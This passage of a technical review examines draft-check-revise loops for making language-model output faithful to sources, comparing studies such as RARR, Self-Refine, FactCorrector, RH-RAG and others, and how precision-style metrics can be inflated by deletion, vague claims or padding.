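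Many proposed rewrites fail the check. The critic flagged 3,014 claims in 916 answers, and the rewriting model proposed 1,686 rewrites, of which 913 passed. The system replaced another 459 claims with source text and deleted the remaining 1,642, so even the version designed to rewrite deleted more than half of the flagged claims. Many of the deleted claims were probably sound, because only 40% of the flags that could be compared with human annotations were right. Of the three repairs compared, deletion removed the most unsupported content but also kept the least text.

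The entailment check tests whether the source supports an edit, but not whether the edit belongs in the text. A sentence copied from the source will pass almost any such check, whatever its subject. In one restaurant description, the system replaced an unsupported claim about the ambience with a source sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming".

Huang, Chan and Ji (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, reduce this risk by also rewarding similarity to the original claim. Their method generates several candidate corrections S for a claim C with evidence E, and picks the one with the highest

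entailment(E, S) + overlap(S, C),

where the overlap measures shared words on a scale from 0 to 1. The original claim is one of the candidates. If the evidence supports it with a score of 0.95, its total is 1.95, and hardly any rewrite can beat that. If the evidence contradicts it, its total may be only 1.02, and a correction with an entailment score of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 wins easily with 1.85.

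Even a critic with many false alarms can make revision safer, because it limits the edits to claims that are more likely to be wrong. Let q be the share of revised claims that are unsupported, R the chance that the reviser fixes such a claim, and D the chance that it turns a supported claim into an unsupported one. Revision reduces the number of errors only if

qR > (1 − q)D.

Suppose R, the share of unsupported claims that the reviser fixes, is 70%. If the reviser works on a whole text in which 5% of claims are unsupported, it must damage fewer than 4% of the supported claims to fix more claims than it damages. If it works only on flagged claims and 40% of the flags are right, it can damage up to 47% of the supported claims it receives. This calculation doesn't count supported claims that the reviser deletes, which are a loss to the reader but not an error.

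### RARR and the balance between support and preservation

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of loop to text written without sources. Google's language model PaLM first writes questions about every point in the text. The system then searches the web for answers and keeps the most relevant passage for each question. PaLM compares each passage with the text in turn. If the two give different answers to the question, PaLM edits the text to agree with the passage. The system rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or more than half of the text.

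Gao and colleagues scored both how well the evidence supports the revised text and how much of the original survives. Without the second measure, an editor could get a perfect score by replacing the text with any retrieved document. Attribution is the share of sentences that human raters consider fully supported by the evidence. Preservation is

I × max(1 − L/n, 0),

where I is 1 if the revision keeps the original's intent and 0 if it doesn't, L is the number of characters inserted, deleted or substituted, and n is the length of the original.

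The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor that had learned from single sentences in Wikipedia.

| Text | Editor | Attribution before | Attribution after | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% | 48.3% | 10.4% |
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4% | 43.4% | 83.1% |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% | 51.7% | 3.8% |
| Chains of reasoning | RARR | 24.5% | 31.5% | 84.6% |
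| Dialogue replies | EFEC | 13.2% | 48.7% | 23.7% |
| Dialogue replies | RARR | 13.2% | 28.3% | 78.1% |

EFEC looks better than RARR on attribution alone, but it often reduced a paragraph to one sentence. From a passage about an Indian pay commission, for example, it kept only the year the commission was created. RARR kept the whole passage and corrected the year of the commission's report from 2016 to 2015.

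Most sentences still lacked full support after RARR's edits, partly because RARR corrects contradictions but tends to leave claims for which it finds no evidence. RARR could have done much better without rewriting more. When Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported everything, they preserved 88% of the text.

The check for disagreement prevents some bad edits. One text said that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search returned a page that said ships' ballast water often spreads invasive species but didn't mention this starfish. When Gao and colleagues removed the check, the editor changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water".

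RARR still made some errors with the check in place. It changed the original network of a 1980s television series from NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, because the retrieved page advertised the series on MeTV. It also corrected the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. A reviser that fixes a claim should therefore also check the sentences that depend on it.

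### Models that check their own work

The simplest loop uses one model to draft, criticize and revise. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) prompted a model to do this for up to four rounds. Each new prompt included all earlier drafts and criticisms so that the model would not repeat its mistakes. The loop clearly improved results on six of seven tasks, including dialogue and programming. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts. Most of the improvement came in the first rounds.

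The seventh task was school mathematics, where GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT said everything looked good in its feedback on 94% of its solutions. Accuracy rose by over five percentage points when an outside source identified the wrong answers. None of the seven tasks required comparing a text with a source document.

Self-correction can make answers worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of review. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5%, because the loop left correct answers unchanged.

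Huang and colleagues also showed that a weak first prompt can make revision look useful. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write sentences containing a long list of given words. Madaan and colleagues had reported that their loop raised the share of words covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, a single pass covered 81.8% of the words, and the loop then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

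Finding errors appears to be harder for models than fixing them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 chains of reasoning and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none in only 53% of cases, while human annotators almost always agreed with one another. When given the mistake's location, models made corrections that improved the results on all five tasks. A small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a prompted large model, which supports using a separate critic.

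Part of the problem may be that models rarely recheck what they have just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested models with the same error placed either in their own answer or in the user's message. Fourteen open models without reasoning training were on average 64.5% less likely to recover from the error when it was in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%. The training data for such models contains almost no examples of self-correction, whereas data from reasoning models contains many.

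The gap was largest for errors that Tsui had planted. When the models saw their own natural errors in a user's message, they caught only 4% to 11%. Checking in a fresh conversation therefore helps a little, but catching most natural errors still requires a more capable critic or more information.

A critic that checks faithfulness can compare each claim with the source, so the objections to self-correction apply less strongly here than to solving mathematics problems without an answer key. Those objections are also based mostly on older models, and newer reasoning models often correct themselves while they work.

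Experiments by Wadhwa and colleagues show that a separate critic helps with faithfulness when it finds errors better than the reviser does, and can be a handicap when it doesn't. They trained Llama 3 8B to write critiques and compared these with human explanations of errors in summaries. When the model had to check every sentence itself, it missed 99% of the errors, because it had learned to answer "no error" almost every time. When MiniCheck first selected the suspect sentences, the same model identified 58% of the errors. GPT-4 identified 76% on its own but only 61% with MiniCheck, because it never saw the sentences that MiniCheck had wrongly accepted.

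### FactCorrector's graph of claims and evidence

Most critics score a claim against one piece of evidence at a time, or take the highest score. In *FACTCORRECTOR* (January 2026), Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues present FactCorrector, which considers conflicting evidence together. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for passages about them, and builds a graph with the claims and passages as nodes. A language model estimates how likely a passage is to entail or contradict a claim or another passage, and these estimates become the links between the nodes.

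The system then calculates the probability that each claim is true. Every claim starts at 0.5 and a passage from a reliable source at 0.99. In a simplified case, suppose two fully reliable passages bear on a claim. One entails it with a probability of 0.9, and the other contradicts it with a probability of 0.6. The odds in favour of the claim are then

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6,

which gives a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86. A checker that takes the maximum entailment score would ignore the contradiction and return 0.9. Links between passages matter too, because a passage that others contradict counts for less.

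FactCorrector labels a claim true if its probability is above 0.5, false if it is below, and unverified if it is exactly 0.5. The reviser gets the false claims with all the passages linked to them. It also gets the unverified claims, which it should remove. The system keeps the new version only if the share of supported claims has risen, and otherwise it stops.

The next table shows the share of supported claims before and after correction on VELI5, a set of answers to questions from Reddit. Half of the answers come from Reddit users, and the other half come from a language model and contain deliberate errors. The last column shows results for a simple prompt that asked the model to correct the answer from memory, without evidence or a critic.

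| Model | Before | FactCorrector | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 97% | 95% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70% | 93% | 91% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 74% | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62% | 84% | 72% |

FactCorrector gained 21 points on average and the simple prompt gained 17, so most of the improvement did not require the graph. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suspect that the models had already seen similar Reddit discussions in training. On history questions, at least 89% of the claims were typically supported from the start. FactCorrector changed those scores little, but the simple prompt lowered them for three of the four models.

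These scores also overstate FactCorrector's performance, because the same critic guides the revisions and produces the scores. The results were less favourable in a small human study of 30 answers, which averaged 2.3 incorrect and 4.4 correct claims each. FactCorrector fixed 67% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 28% of the correct ones, so it fixed roughly 1.6 errors and lost 1.2 correct claims per answer.

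A test on 100 true claims supports the same conclusion. An LLM judge found that FactCorrector kept the meaning of 87% of them with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama. The simple prompt kept the meaning of only 17% to 30%.

Building the graph also takes a lot of computation, because the system compares every claim with every passage. An answer with 20 claims and 60 different passages requires about 1,200 calls to a language model, not counting comparisons between passages. If the reviser changes the answer, the system has to check the new version too.

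### VERITYGATE's rules for structured evidence

When the evidence is a table or the output of a program, fixed rules can replace some of the critic's judgments. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes such a system for credit card recommendations. A conventional program calculates which cards suit a customer best, and a language model explains the result. For each claim, the model must list the evidence entries, names and numbers it used, and state the claim's type.

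Each claim then has to pass four rules, or gates:

1. Every evidence entry it cites exists.
2. Every name it lists appears in the program's output.
3. Every number it lists matches a number in the output exactly.
4. The evidence is of the right type, so that a comparison of two cards, for example, cites an entry that compares them.

One claim was that a card beat "amex-gold" on restaurant spending by $691.60. It failed the second gate because the output contained the amount but not "amex-gold". The model receives the exact reason for each failure and can revise its claims once. The system keeps whichever version has fewer failures and shows the user only the claims that pass. Checking 14 claims takes about nine millionths of a second, so nearly all the waiting time comes from the language model.

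The table shows the effect of one repair on 150 explanations per model.

| Model | Claims that pass, before | Claims that pass, after | Passing claims per explanation, before | Passing claims per explanation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

True claims could fail, so the low pass rates do not mean that most of the claims were false. After the repair, all 841 of Sonnet's failed claims broke the fourth rule, usually because they cited the wrong type of evidence entry. The third rule rejects 2400.0 if the output has 2400.00. Three people judged a sample of claims by whether the names and numbers appeared in the evidence, and the majority agreed with the first three gates on only half of 24 claims. The gates can also miss errors because they check only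 what the model lists, so an invented number passes if the model writes it in a sentence but leaves it off the list.

A second repair raised Sonnet's pass rate by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. Even the first repair helped less than the pass rates suggest. Judging by the figures, Sonnet wrote about 13.7 claims per explanation before the first repair and 12.3 after it, so the pass rate rose while the number of passing claims fell. The rule for choosing between versions encourages this, since a shorter explanation has fewer claims that can fail. A rule that counted passing claims would avoid the problem, though it could favour long explanations instead.

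## Does drafting, checking and revising beat writing once?

A revised text usually has fewer unsupported claims than its first draft. This alone does not show that checking and revising is worthwhile, because the process also uses more computation than writing once, often draws on more evidence and tends to shorten the text. Recent studies mostly compare the revised text with its own first draft, and the gains they report are small or uncertain when the model writing the text is strong.

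### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison between revising and writing once should give both the same writer, the same evidence and equally clear instructions. If a loop searches for new passages whenever a claim fails, its text may improve because of those passages, and a single pass that had them from the start might do as well. A revision prompt is also often stricter than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly at the start of one Self-Refine task, the benefit of revising disappeared.

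The single pass should also get as much computation as the loop. A loop with two revisions writes the text about three times. With the same budget, the writer could produce three separate drafts and the critic could pick the one with the fewest flags. This removes a larger share of the unsupported claims when the text is short. Suppose again that each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, and that the critic makes no mistakes. A draft of 20 claims then has one unsupported claim on average, and the best of three drafts has 0.28. A loop that lowered the average from 1 to 0.4 would improve on its first draft but still do worse than the best of three. With 100 claims, choosing among three drafts lowers the average only from 5 to 3.2, which leaves revision more room to do better on long reports.

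People, or at least a model unrelated to the critic, should score the text, because the critic's own score will rise even where the critic is wrong.

The score must also be consistent enough to show a difference between drafts. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 counted the unsupported claims in the same long review four times and got 47, 85, 85 and 97. With a judge like that, one count before revision and one after could show a large improvement by chance.

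Finally, a comparison should report how much sound material the text lost.

### Small writers with an NLI critic

The most direct test of an NLI critic comes from *RH-RAG*, a system for organizations that cannot send confidential documents to an outside company. It uses open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to write long reports, one section at a time. An NLI model checks the claims in each section against retrieved passages. If it finds support for fewer than 80% of them, the system searches for more evidence and revises the unsupported sentences, up to three times.

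The evaluation used 170 requests about 60 books, financial reports and court cases. The table compares the full system with a version without a checker, with Mistral 7B as the writer.

| Documents | AlignScore, no checker | AlignScore, with checker | SummaC, no checker | SummaC, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 73.3 | 76.7 | 41.7 | 47.6 |
| Financial reports | 74.2 | 78.5 | 42.8 | 48.7 |
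| Court cases | 73.7 | 78.3 | 41.4 | 47.5 |

The gains are similar for all three kinds of document, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they overstate the effect of checking alone, because the loop also retrieved new passages for every failed claim. The version without a checker used only the passages it first retrieved and wrote each section once, with no extra drafts to match the loop's revisions. Both scores come from entailment critics, which may miss the same errors as the checker, and nobody rated the reports' faithfulness by hand.

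A stronger model scored about the same without a loop. GPT-4o, writing in a single pass from retrieved passages, had an AlignScore of 79.1 on the books, 78.8 on the financial reports and 77.6 on the court cases. A team that can choose its model could therefore have gained about as much by switching to a stronger one. The loop is more valuable to the organizations *RH-RAG* is meant for, which have to run a small model on their own hardware.

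Raising the required share of supported text from 80% to 90% improved both scores only slightly. It also caused needless revisions, mainly in the legal reports, and these sometimes made the text less fluent.

Even so, 80% is a lenient requirement, since a section can pass with a fifth of its claims unsupported. The paper's sample report, a guide to financial independence based on *Rich Dad Poor Dad*, includes a warning that "a short memory of the document's guide" is not enough. This makes no sense in a guide about money, and probably comes from the notes on earlier sections that the system gives the writer. The report also repeats the same advice about cash flow and "the right people" in section after section. This repetition can pass every entailment check, because the source supports the advice each time.

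### What false alarms do to sound text

RH-RAG's scores are for finished reports, so they don't show what happens to each flagged claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from Leiden University, works on single claims. It compares four versions of the same 916 answers: the original, one with the flagged claims deleted, one with them replaced by source text, and one with them rewritten. Three language models then judged whether each version contained anything unsupported.

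| Version | Text kept | Unfaithful, by Qwen 2.5 32B | Unfaithful, by Llama 3.1 70B | Unfaithful, by Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | about 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

In all three judges' ratings, every repair helps and deletion helps most, but the size of the effect varies widely. Deletion lowered the share of unfaithful answers by 39 percentage points in Qwen's ratings and by 4 in Gemma's. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges were also far stricter than human annotators, accepting only 26%, 22% and 2% of the 176 original answers in which the annotators had found no errors.

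The human annotations allow a better estimate for deletion, because that version removes exactly the claims the critic flagged. Of the 6,921 claims that the researchers matched to the annotations, 1,206 were unsupported. The critic, a prompted Qwen model, flagged 1,035 of the unsupported claims and 1,549 supported ones, which gives a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.40. Deleting all the flagged claims would lower the share of unsupported claims from 17% to 4%, but it would also remove about three supported claims for every two unsupported ones.

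By this count, at most 171 of the 916 answers (19%) would still contain a marked error after deletion, not counting errors in the roughly 1,000 claims that the researchers could not match. By the judges' verdicts, the figure is between 54% and 95%. Either the annotators missed many errors or the judges flag many correct claims, and a team that relied on the judges alone could not tell which.

The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators considered clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. Across all 176, deletion kept 75% of the text and rewriting kept 90%, so a false alarm does less damage when the system rewrites instead of deleting.

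Checking whole answers first prevented much more of this damage. The separate critic that selected the 916 answers had passed 1,581 clean ones, so the repair system never touched them and edited only about 8% of the clean answers in the full set. But the critic also missed 203 faulty answers, which were never repaired.

Changing the threshold would have helped less. With the claim threshold at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the critic's precision would have been 0.46 and its recall 0.79. The right threshold also varied with the task. At 0.5, the critic flagged half of the claims in answers to questions but a third of those in summaries.

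### Repairing while the text is being written

A system can also check each piece of text before it writes the next, so that an error does not spread. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026) tested this in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, using podcast scripts in which a host questions an expert about a document. Such scripts easily drift from their source. For example, Google's NotebookLM produced a script from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture, and the script mentioned ChatGPT, which did not exist until 2022.

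Their critic is a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on about 27,000 turns of dialogue that a larger Llama model wrote and labelled. When it flags a turn, the writer can rewrite it once, using only facts stated in the document. The critic is far from perfect, with an F1 score of 67.3% for finding unfaithful turns in held-out dialogue.

The loop still improved the scripts of all five writers. With GPT-4o as the writer, average faithfulness on a five-point scale rose from 4.2 to 4.4 for 20 documents like those in the training data, and from 4.0 to 4.4 for 20 documents of other kinds. Coverage of the document's main points fell by 0.1 in both groups. The smallest writer, Qwen 2.5 14B, gained less faithfulness on documents like those in the training data (from 4.1 to 4.2) and lost more coverage (from 3.8 to 3.5).

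GPT-4o gave these scores, so it was judging its own scripts. Dutta and colleagues repeated the scoring with Qwen 2.5 72B and found slightly larger gains for GPT-4o, at 0.4 and 0.5. They also had people rate 328 turns from unrepaired scripts. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.63, much higher than any of the six older measures they tried. That supports the direction of the result, but people did not rate the repaired scripts.

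The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critic. The rewriting prompt requires facts to be stated in the document, so rewriting the whole script with that prompt, without the critic, might have improved it as much. Some of the corrections may also matter little to listeners. In the paper's example, the host asks in the flagged turn why it is important to understand human impacts on the environment, and the repaired turn keeps closer to the course handout the podcast is about. Even if a host's question is off topic, it is unlikely to misinform anyone.

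The critic's false alarms probably did little harm here, because the system rewrites flagged turns and never deletes them.

### Stronger writers leave less to repair

The models generating text in the studies so far are small or date from 2024. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, tested a loop with GPT-5.4. Their system answers questions from staff at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois, using its logbooks, maintenance records, technical documents and chat messages.

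This loop repeats the search instead of editing claims. It gives each draft the score

s = 0.4ρ + 0.3g + 0.3c − 0.05n,

where ρ is the relevance of the retrieved passages, g is how well they support the draft, c is the draft's completeness and n is the number of names in the draft that the system cannot find in its database of equipment and events. If s is below 0.4, the system broadens the query and tries again, up to twice. It also does so if less than half of the retrieved evidence holds up or if it cannot verify three or more names.

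On 50 questions, the draft-check-revise loop lowered the share of unsupported claims from 9.4% to 7.9%. When the system also searched its database of equipment and events, the loop lowered the share from 11.3% to 8.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude models did the scoring, so the judge and the writer came from different companies.

In a smaller test, by contrast, the share of unsupported claims was slightly higher with the loop (7.7%) than without it (7.1%). This test used 19 of the questions, chosen to include many hard ones. The answers with the loop contained more of the essential facts (64.5% against 57.9%), but that difference was uncertain too. Together, the two tests are compatible with either a small benefit or none.

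Other parts of the system made a larger difference on the same 19 questions. Before the loop runs, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checks whether the draft answers the question, cites its sources well and is concise. A draft that fails gets one rewrite. Without this check, the share of unsupported claims rose from 7.7% to 11.4%, while the share of essential facts included barely changed. Replacing the model that ranks the retrieved passages with an older method raised the share of unsupported claims to 30.0%. This was the only change that had a clearly significant effect on the essential facts included, but the older method failed so often that the comparison exaggerates the value of good ranking.

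The choice of writing model also mattered more than the revision loop. Sainju and colleagues tested ten models with the same retrieval system, and the share of unsupported claims ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, had the lowest share, below that of GPT-5.4.

### Requiring a quotation for every claim

Li and Shi tested revision with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on an even harder task, writing a thorough review of a long document. The models first transcribed the document from page images, then wrote the review from the transcript alone. They sometimes added details from memory. For example, one transcript cites only "Reference 2 (Cotter)", but Claude's review gives the year 1965 and a report number.

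Quote-grounded refinement is meant to prevent this. The model must attach a verbatim quotation from the transcript to every claim, then rewrite the review. Having to find a quotation serves as the check, so there is no separate entailment critic. The next table shows averages over five runs, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Coverage is the share of about 50 facts from the document that appear in the review.

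| Document | Writer | Unsupported claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural vibration (42 pages) | Gemini | 7.8 → 3.6 | 54% → 66% |
| Heat pipes (104 pages) | Gemini | 14.4 → 10.6 | 63% → 46% |
| Heat pipes (104 pages) | Claude | 14.8 → 14.2 | 93% → 74% |
| Fairness in AI (53 pages) | Gemini | 15.6 → 21.8 | 36% → 36% |
| Fairness in AI (53 pages) | Claude | 21.0 → 21.8 | 58% → 40% |
| Shock and vibration (176 pages) | Claude | 62.8 → 49.8 | 74% → 56% |
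| Very strong magnetic fields (75 pages) | Claude | 40.6 → 32.2 | 90% → 64% |

Revision clearly improved the review in only the first of the seven cases. In three others it reduced unsupported claims but also coverage, and in the remaining three it brought no improvement. On average, the number of unsupported claims fell by 13% and coverage fell by 18%. The revised reviews contain fewer errors largely because they contain less content. Li and Shi attribute the lost coverage to the rewriting step, which compresses the text each time.

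In one run, the method appeared to fix Claude's additions to the heat pipe review, but the effect vanished when Li and Shi averaged over five runs. Many reports of successful revision loops rest on one run per text, so some of those effects may also disappear when the runs are repeated.

Their other experiments show that a second pass can help without any critic. They compared reviews Gemini wrote directly from 21 recordings and scanned documents with reviews it wrote after first transcribing them. Writing from a transcript reduced unsupported claims by an average of 3.9 per review and raised coverage by 12 percentage points. Most of the content missing from the direct reviews appeared in Gemini's own transcripts, so the model could extract it but left it out when writing directly.

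They also tested whether extra computation in a single pass would have the same effect, varying Gemini's reasoning budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens on eight of the sources. The largest budget gave almost the same coverage as the default. For a lecture at MIT, coverage was 77% with the default budget, 81% with the largest and 98% with two passes. The model used the additional reasoning to plan the review, not to write down more of what the source contained. More reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for a second pass on this kind of task, though they did not test writing several complete drafts and keeping the best one.

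### More rounds add little

Sainju and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds of checking and revising and found that most of the improvement came from the first, with no consistent benefit from later ones. They set the limit at two.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, studied repeated revision in question answering, without source documents or an outside critic. Their measure is the information that a revision adds about the correct answer. A model answers each question ten times before revising and ten times after. If the share of correct answers is p₁ before and p₂ after, the gain in bits is

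log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₁.

An increase from 40% to 80% is therefore a gain of one bit, and no change is a gain of zero. On 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, the gain from a first revision was close to zero or slightly negative for all five models tested. Over up to five rounds, nearly all of any gain came in the first. A second model's answer helped only if that model was the stronger one, and only once. GPT-5.2, a newer model, became slightly less accurate after one revision, falling from 84.2% to 83.1%.

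This is also one of the few experiments that control for computation. Tao and colleagues compared revising an answer with answering the question again from scratch, which takes about the same amount of computation. Over three tasks and five models, revision was significantly worse in six of the 15 comparisons, including all five on rating film reviews. It was significantly better in only one comparison, where it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on questions about the order of events from 53.0% to 54.8%. The instruction to agree or disagree with an earlier answer caused part of the harm on film reviews, since a neutral instruction led to fewer changes and a smaller loss.

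All five models did better when told whether their first answer was right or wrong than when they revised unaided, by between 1 and 7 percentage points. They corrected only 17% to 41% of the answers they were told were wrong, while guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. Much of the benefit came from leaving correct answers unchanged, which the models did at least 97% of the time.

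These results apply only partly to faithfulness. A writer working from a document can reread it when revising, whereas a model revising a mathematics answer has nothing new to consult. But the writer usually had the document for the first draft too, so a critic helps mostly by identifying which sentences to recheck. In a second round, the same critic checks nearly the same text and tends to miss the same errors. A later round is more useful when it brings new evidence or when the last revision introduced an error that the critic can catch.

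The signal in this experiment was also always correct. A critic whose flags are right 40% of the time would send many correct claims for revision, which would remove much of the protection for correct answers.

### When a loop is worth the delay

The table brings the six experiments together.

| Study | Writer | Critic | Compared with | Result | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RH-RAG* | Mistral 7B | NLI model, up to three revisions | same system without the checker | AlignScore up by 3.4 to 4.6 points | entailment critics |
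| *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | models in RAGTruth | prompted Qwen 2.5 32B, one repair | untouched answers | 1.5 to 39 points fewer unfaithful answers, with 64% to 80% of the text kept | three language models |
| Dutta and colleagues | GPT-4o (one of five) | trained Llama 3.1 8B, one rewrite per turn | unrepaired scripts | faithfulness up by 0.2 to 0.4 of five points, coverage down by 0.1 | GPT-4o, with Qwen 2.5 72B as a second judge |
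| Sainju and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | combined score, up to two new searches | same system without the loop | unsupported claims down from 9.4% to 7.9%, not significant | Claude models |
| Li and Shi | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 | quotations found by the writer | reviews without this step | one improvement, three trade-offs, three losses | GPT-5.4 |
| Tao and colleagues | five models from 2024 and 2025 | none | answering again from scratch | mostly no gain, sometimes a loss | known answers |

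None of the first five studies compared revision with choosing the best of several single-pass drafts, so none shows that revision beats the best of three. The case for a revision loop is strongest when the first draft is weak. Li and Shi's two-step reviews gained most where the direct review had covered least (a correlation of −0.45). Some of that correlation would arise by chance, because a draft that happens to score badly once will tend to score better the next time. But the same tendency appears across the studies, with clear gains for a 7-billion-parameter writing model and uncertain ones for GPT-5.4. Newer writing models are already in use, and if they make fewer errors, a larger share of the critic's flags will be false alarms.

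Long texts are the other case where revision works well. Choosing among whole drafts works poorly for a report of 100 claims, but a revision loop can fix the few bad sentences and leave the rest unchanged. The loop should rewrite flagged claims using the source and delete only those it cannot repair. One round of revision gives most of the benefit.

The delay comes mainly from searching and rewriting, since small entailment critics are fast. In a test with ten demanding queries, the system at the X-ray facility took between 40 and 178 seconds, depending on the model that planned the searches, and most of that time was spent on retrieval. Revisions also have to run in sequence. If a report takes a minute to write, two complete rewrites bring the total to at least three minutes, while three drafts written in parallel still take about one.

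When someone is waiting at a chat window, it is therefore usually better to improve the writing model or the retrieval, or to choose among parallel drafts, than to revise. A few extra minutes hardly matter for a long report that people will rely on for weeks, so one round of checking and rewriting is worth trying there. The team should compare a sample of revised reports with their first drafts by hand, counting the sound claims lost as well as the errors removed.

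## Does a higher entailment score mean a better text?

When a system chooses or revises texts to raise an entailment score, the score can go up without the texts getting better. The score is only an estimate of faithfulness, because every critic makes mistakes. Faithfulness is also only one part of quality, since a good text answers the question, covers the important points and tells readers something new. A system that optimises the score will therefore tend to keep texts that the critic scores too highly, as well as faithful texts that have become worse in ways the score doesn't measure.

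Revision gives the critic several chances to be wrong about the same claim. Suppose a reviser only rewords an unsupported claim, and the critic has a 20% chance of missing it in each new wording. If the errors are independent, the critic has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of accepting at least one of three rewordings. Revision then stops at the version the critic wrongly accepted. The true figure is probably lower, because a critic tends to judge similar wordings alike, so its errors are not independent.

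### Counting what the answer still contains

Even a perfect critic can give the same score to a good answer and a useless one. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, one for each fact it should contain, and the source supports eight of the claims, or 80%. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises the supported share to 100%, and so does deleting everything except one supported claim.

A coverage measure can tell these versions apart. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, use a common one. If an answer has T claims, of which S have support, and a good answer should have about K supported claims, then

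- precision is P = S / T,
- recall is R = min(1, S / K),
- and the combined score, F1@K, is 2PR / (P + R).

The table shows the results of applying this to five versions of the answer, with K = 10. The last column instead shows the results of checking each version against the list of ten facts.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1@K | Listed facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 8 |
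| Unsupported claims deleted | 100% | 80% | 0.89 | 8 |
| Unsupported claims corrected | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 10 |
| All but one supported claim deleted | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 1 |
| Draft with ten true but irrelevant claims added | 90% | 100% | 0.95 | 8 |

F1@K distinguishes the careful deletion from the drastic one. But it gives the padded draft 0.95, more than the version without the two unsupported claims, because it counts supported claims regardless of their topic. A list of facts avoids this mistake, although someone has to write one for every question.

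### Deleting and retreating to vague claims

A model can rank first on precision by leaving out most of what would make its answers useful. Amatya and colleagues retrained one language model with each of five published methods for making models more factual and compared the results. One method, FAITH, rewards short answers. After training with FAITH, the model averaged 0.4 supported claims per biography, down from 12.0. It still had the highest precision of the six models, at 37.4%, compared with 35.1% for the original model, but its recall was 1.9%, compared with the original's 47.2%.

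The score of a nearly empty text also depends on how the evaluation treats answers with no claims. On general questions, the checker could usually extract no claims from the FAITH model's answers. The model's precision was 10.1% with such answers counted as zero and 78.1% with them excluded.

The damage from vague claims is harder to see, because the text keeps its length. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B to write biographies full of obvious statements, such as that a footballer plays in a football league. They scored the results with FActScore, in this case the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The model's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, and the obvious ones scored 83.0%. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with the same method. Biographies that repeated a few safe facts in different words also scored well, at 78.0% for Mistral.

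Their remedy, CORE, uses entailment models to decide which claims should count. It starts with statements that are true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists or breathes. Each claim c in the text then gets the weight

−log P(c | obvious statements),

where P is the probability that c is true given those statements alone. A claim with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 gets 6.9. CORE selects the claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that none of them entails another, which removes repetition. With CORE, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's score fell to 0.7%.

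### Copying and filler

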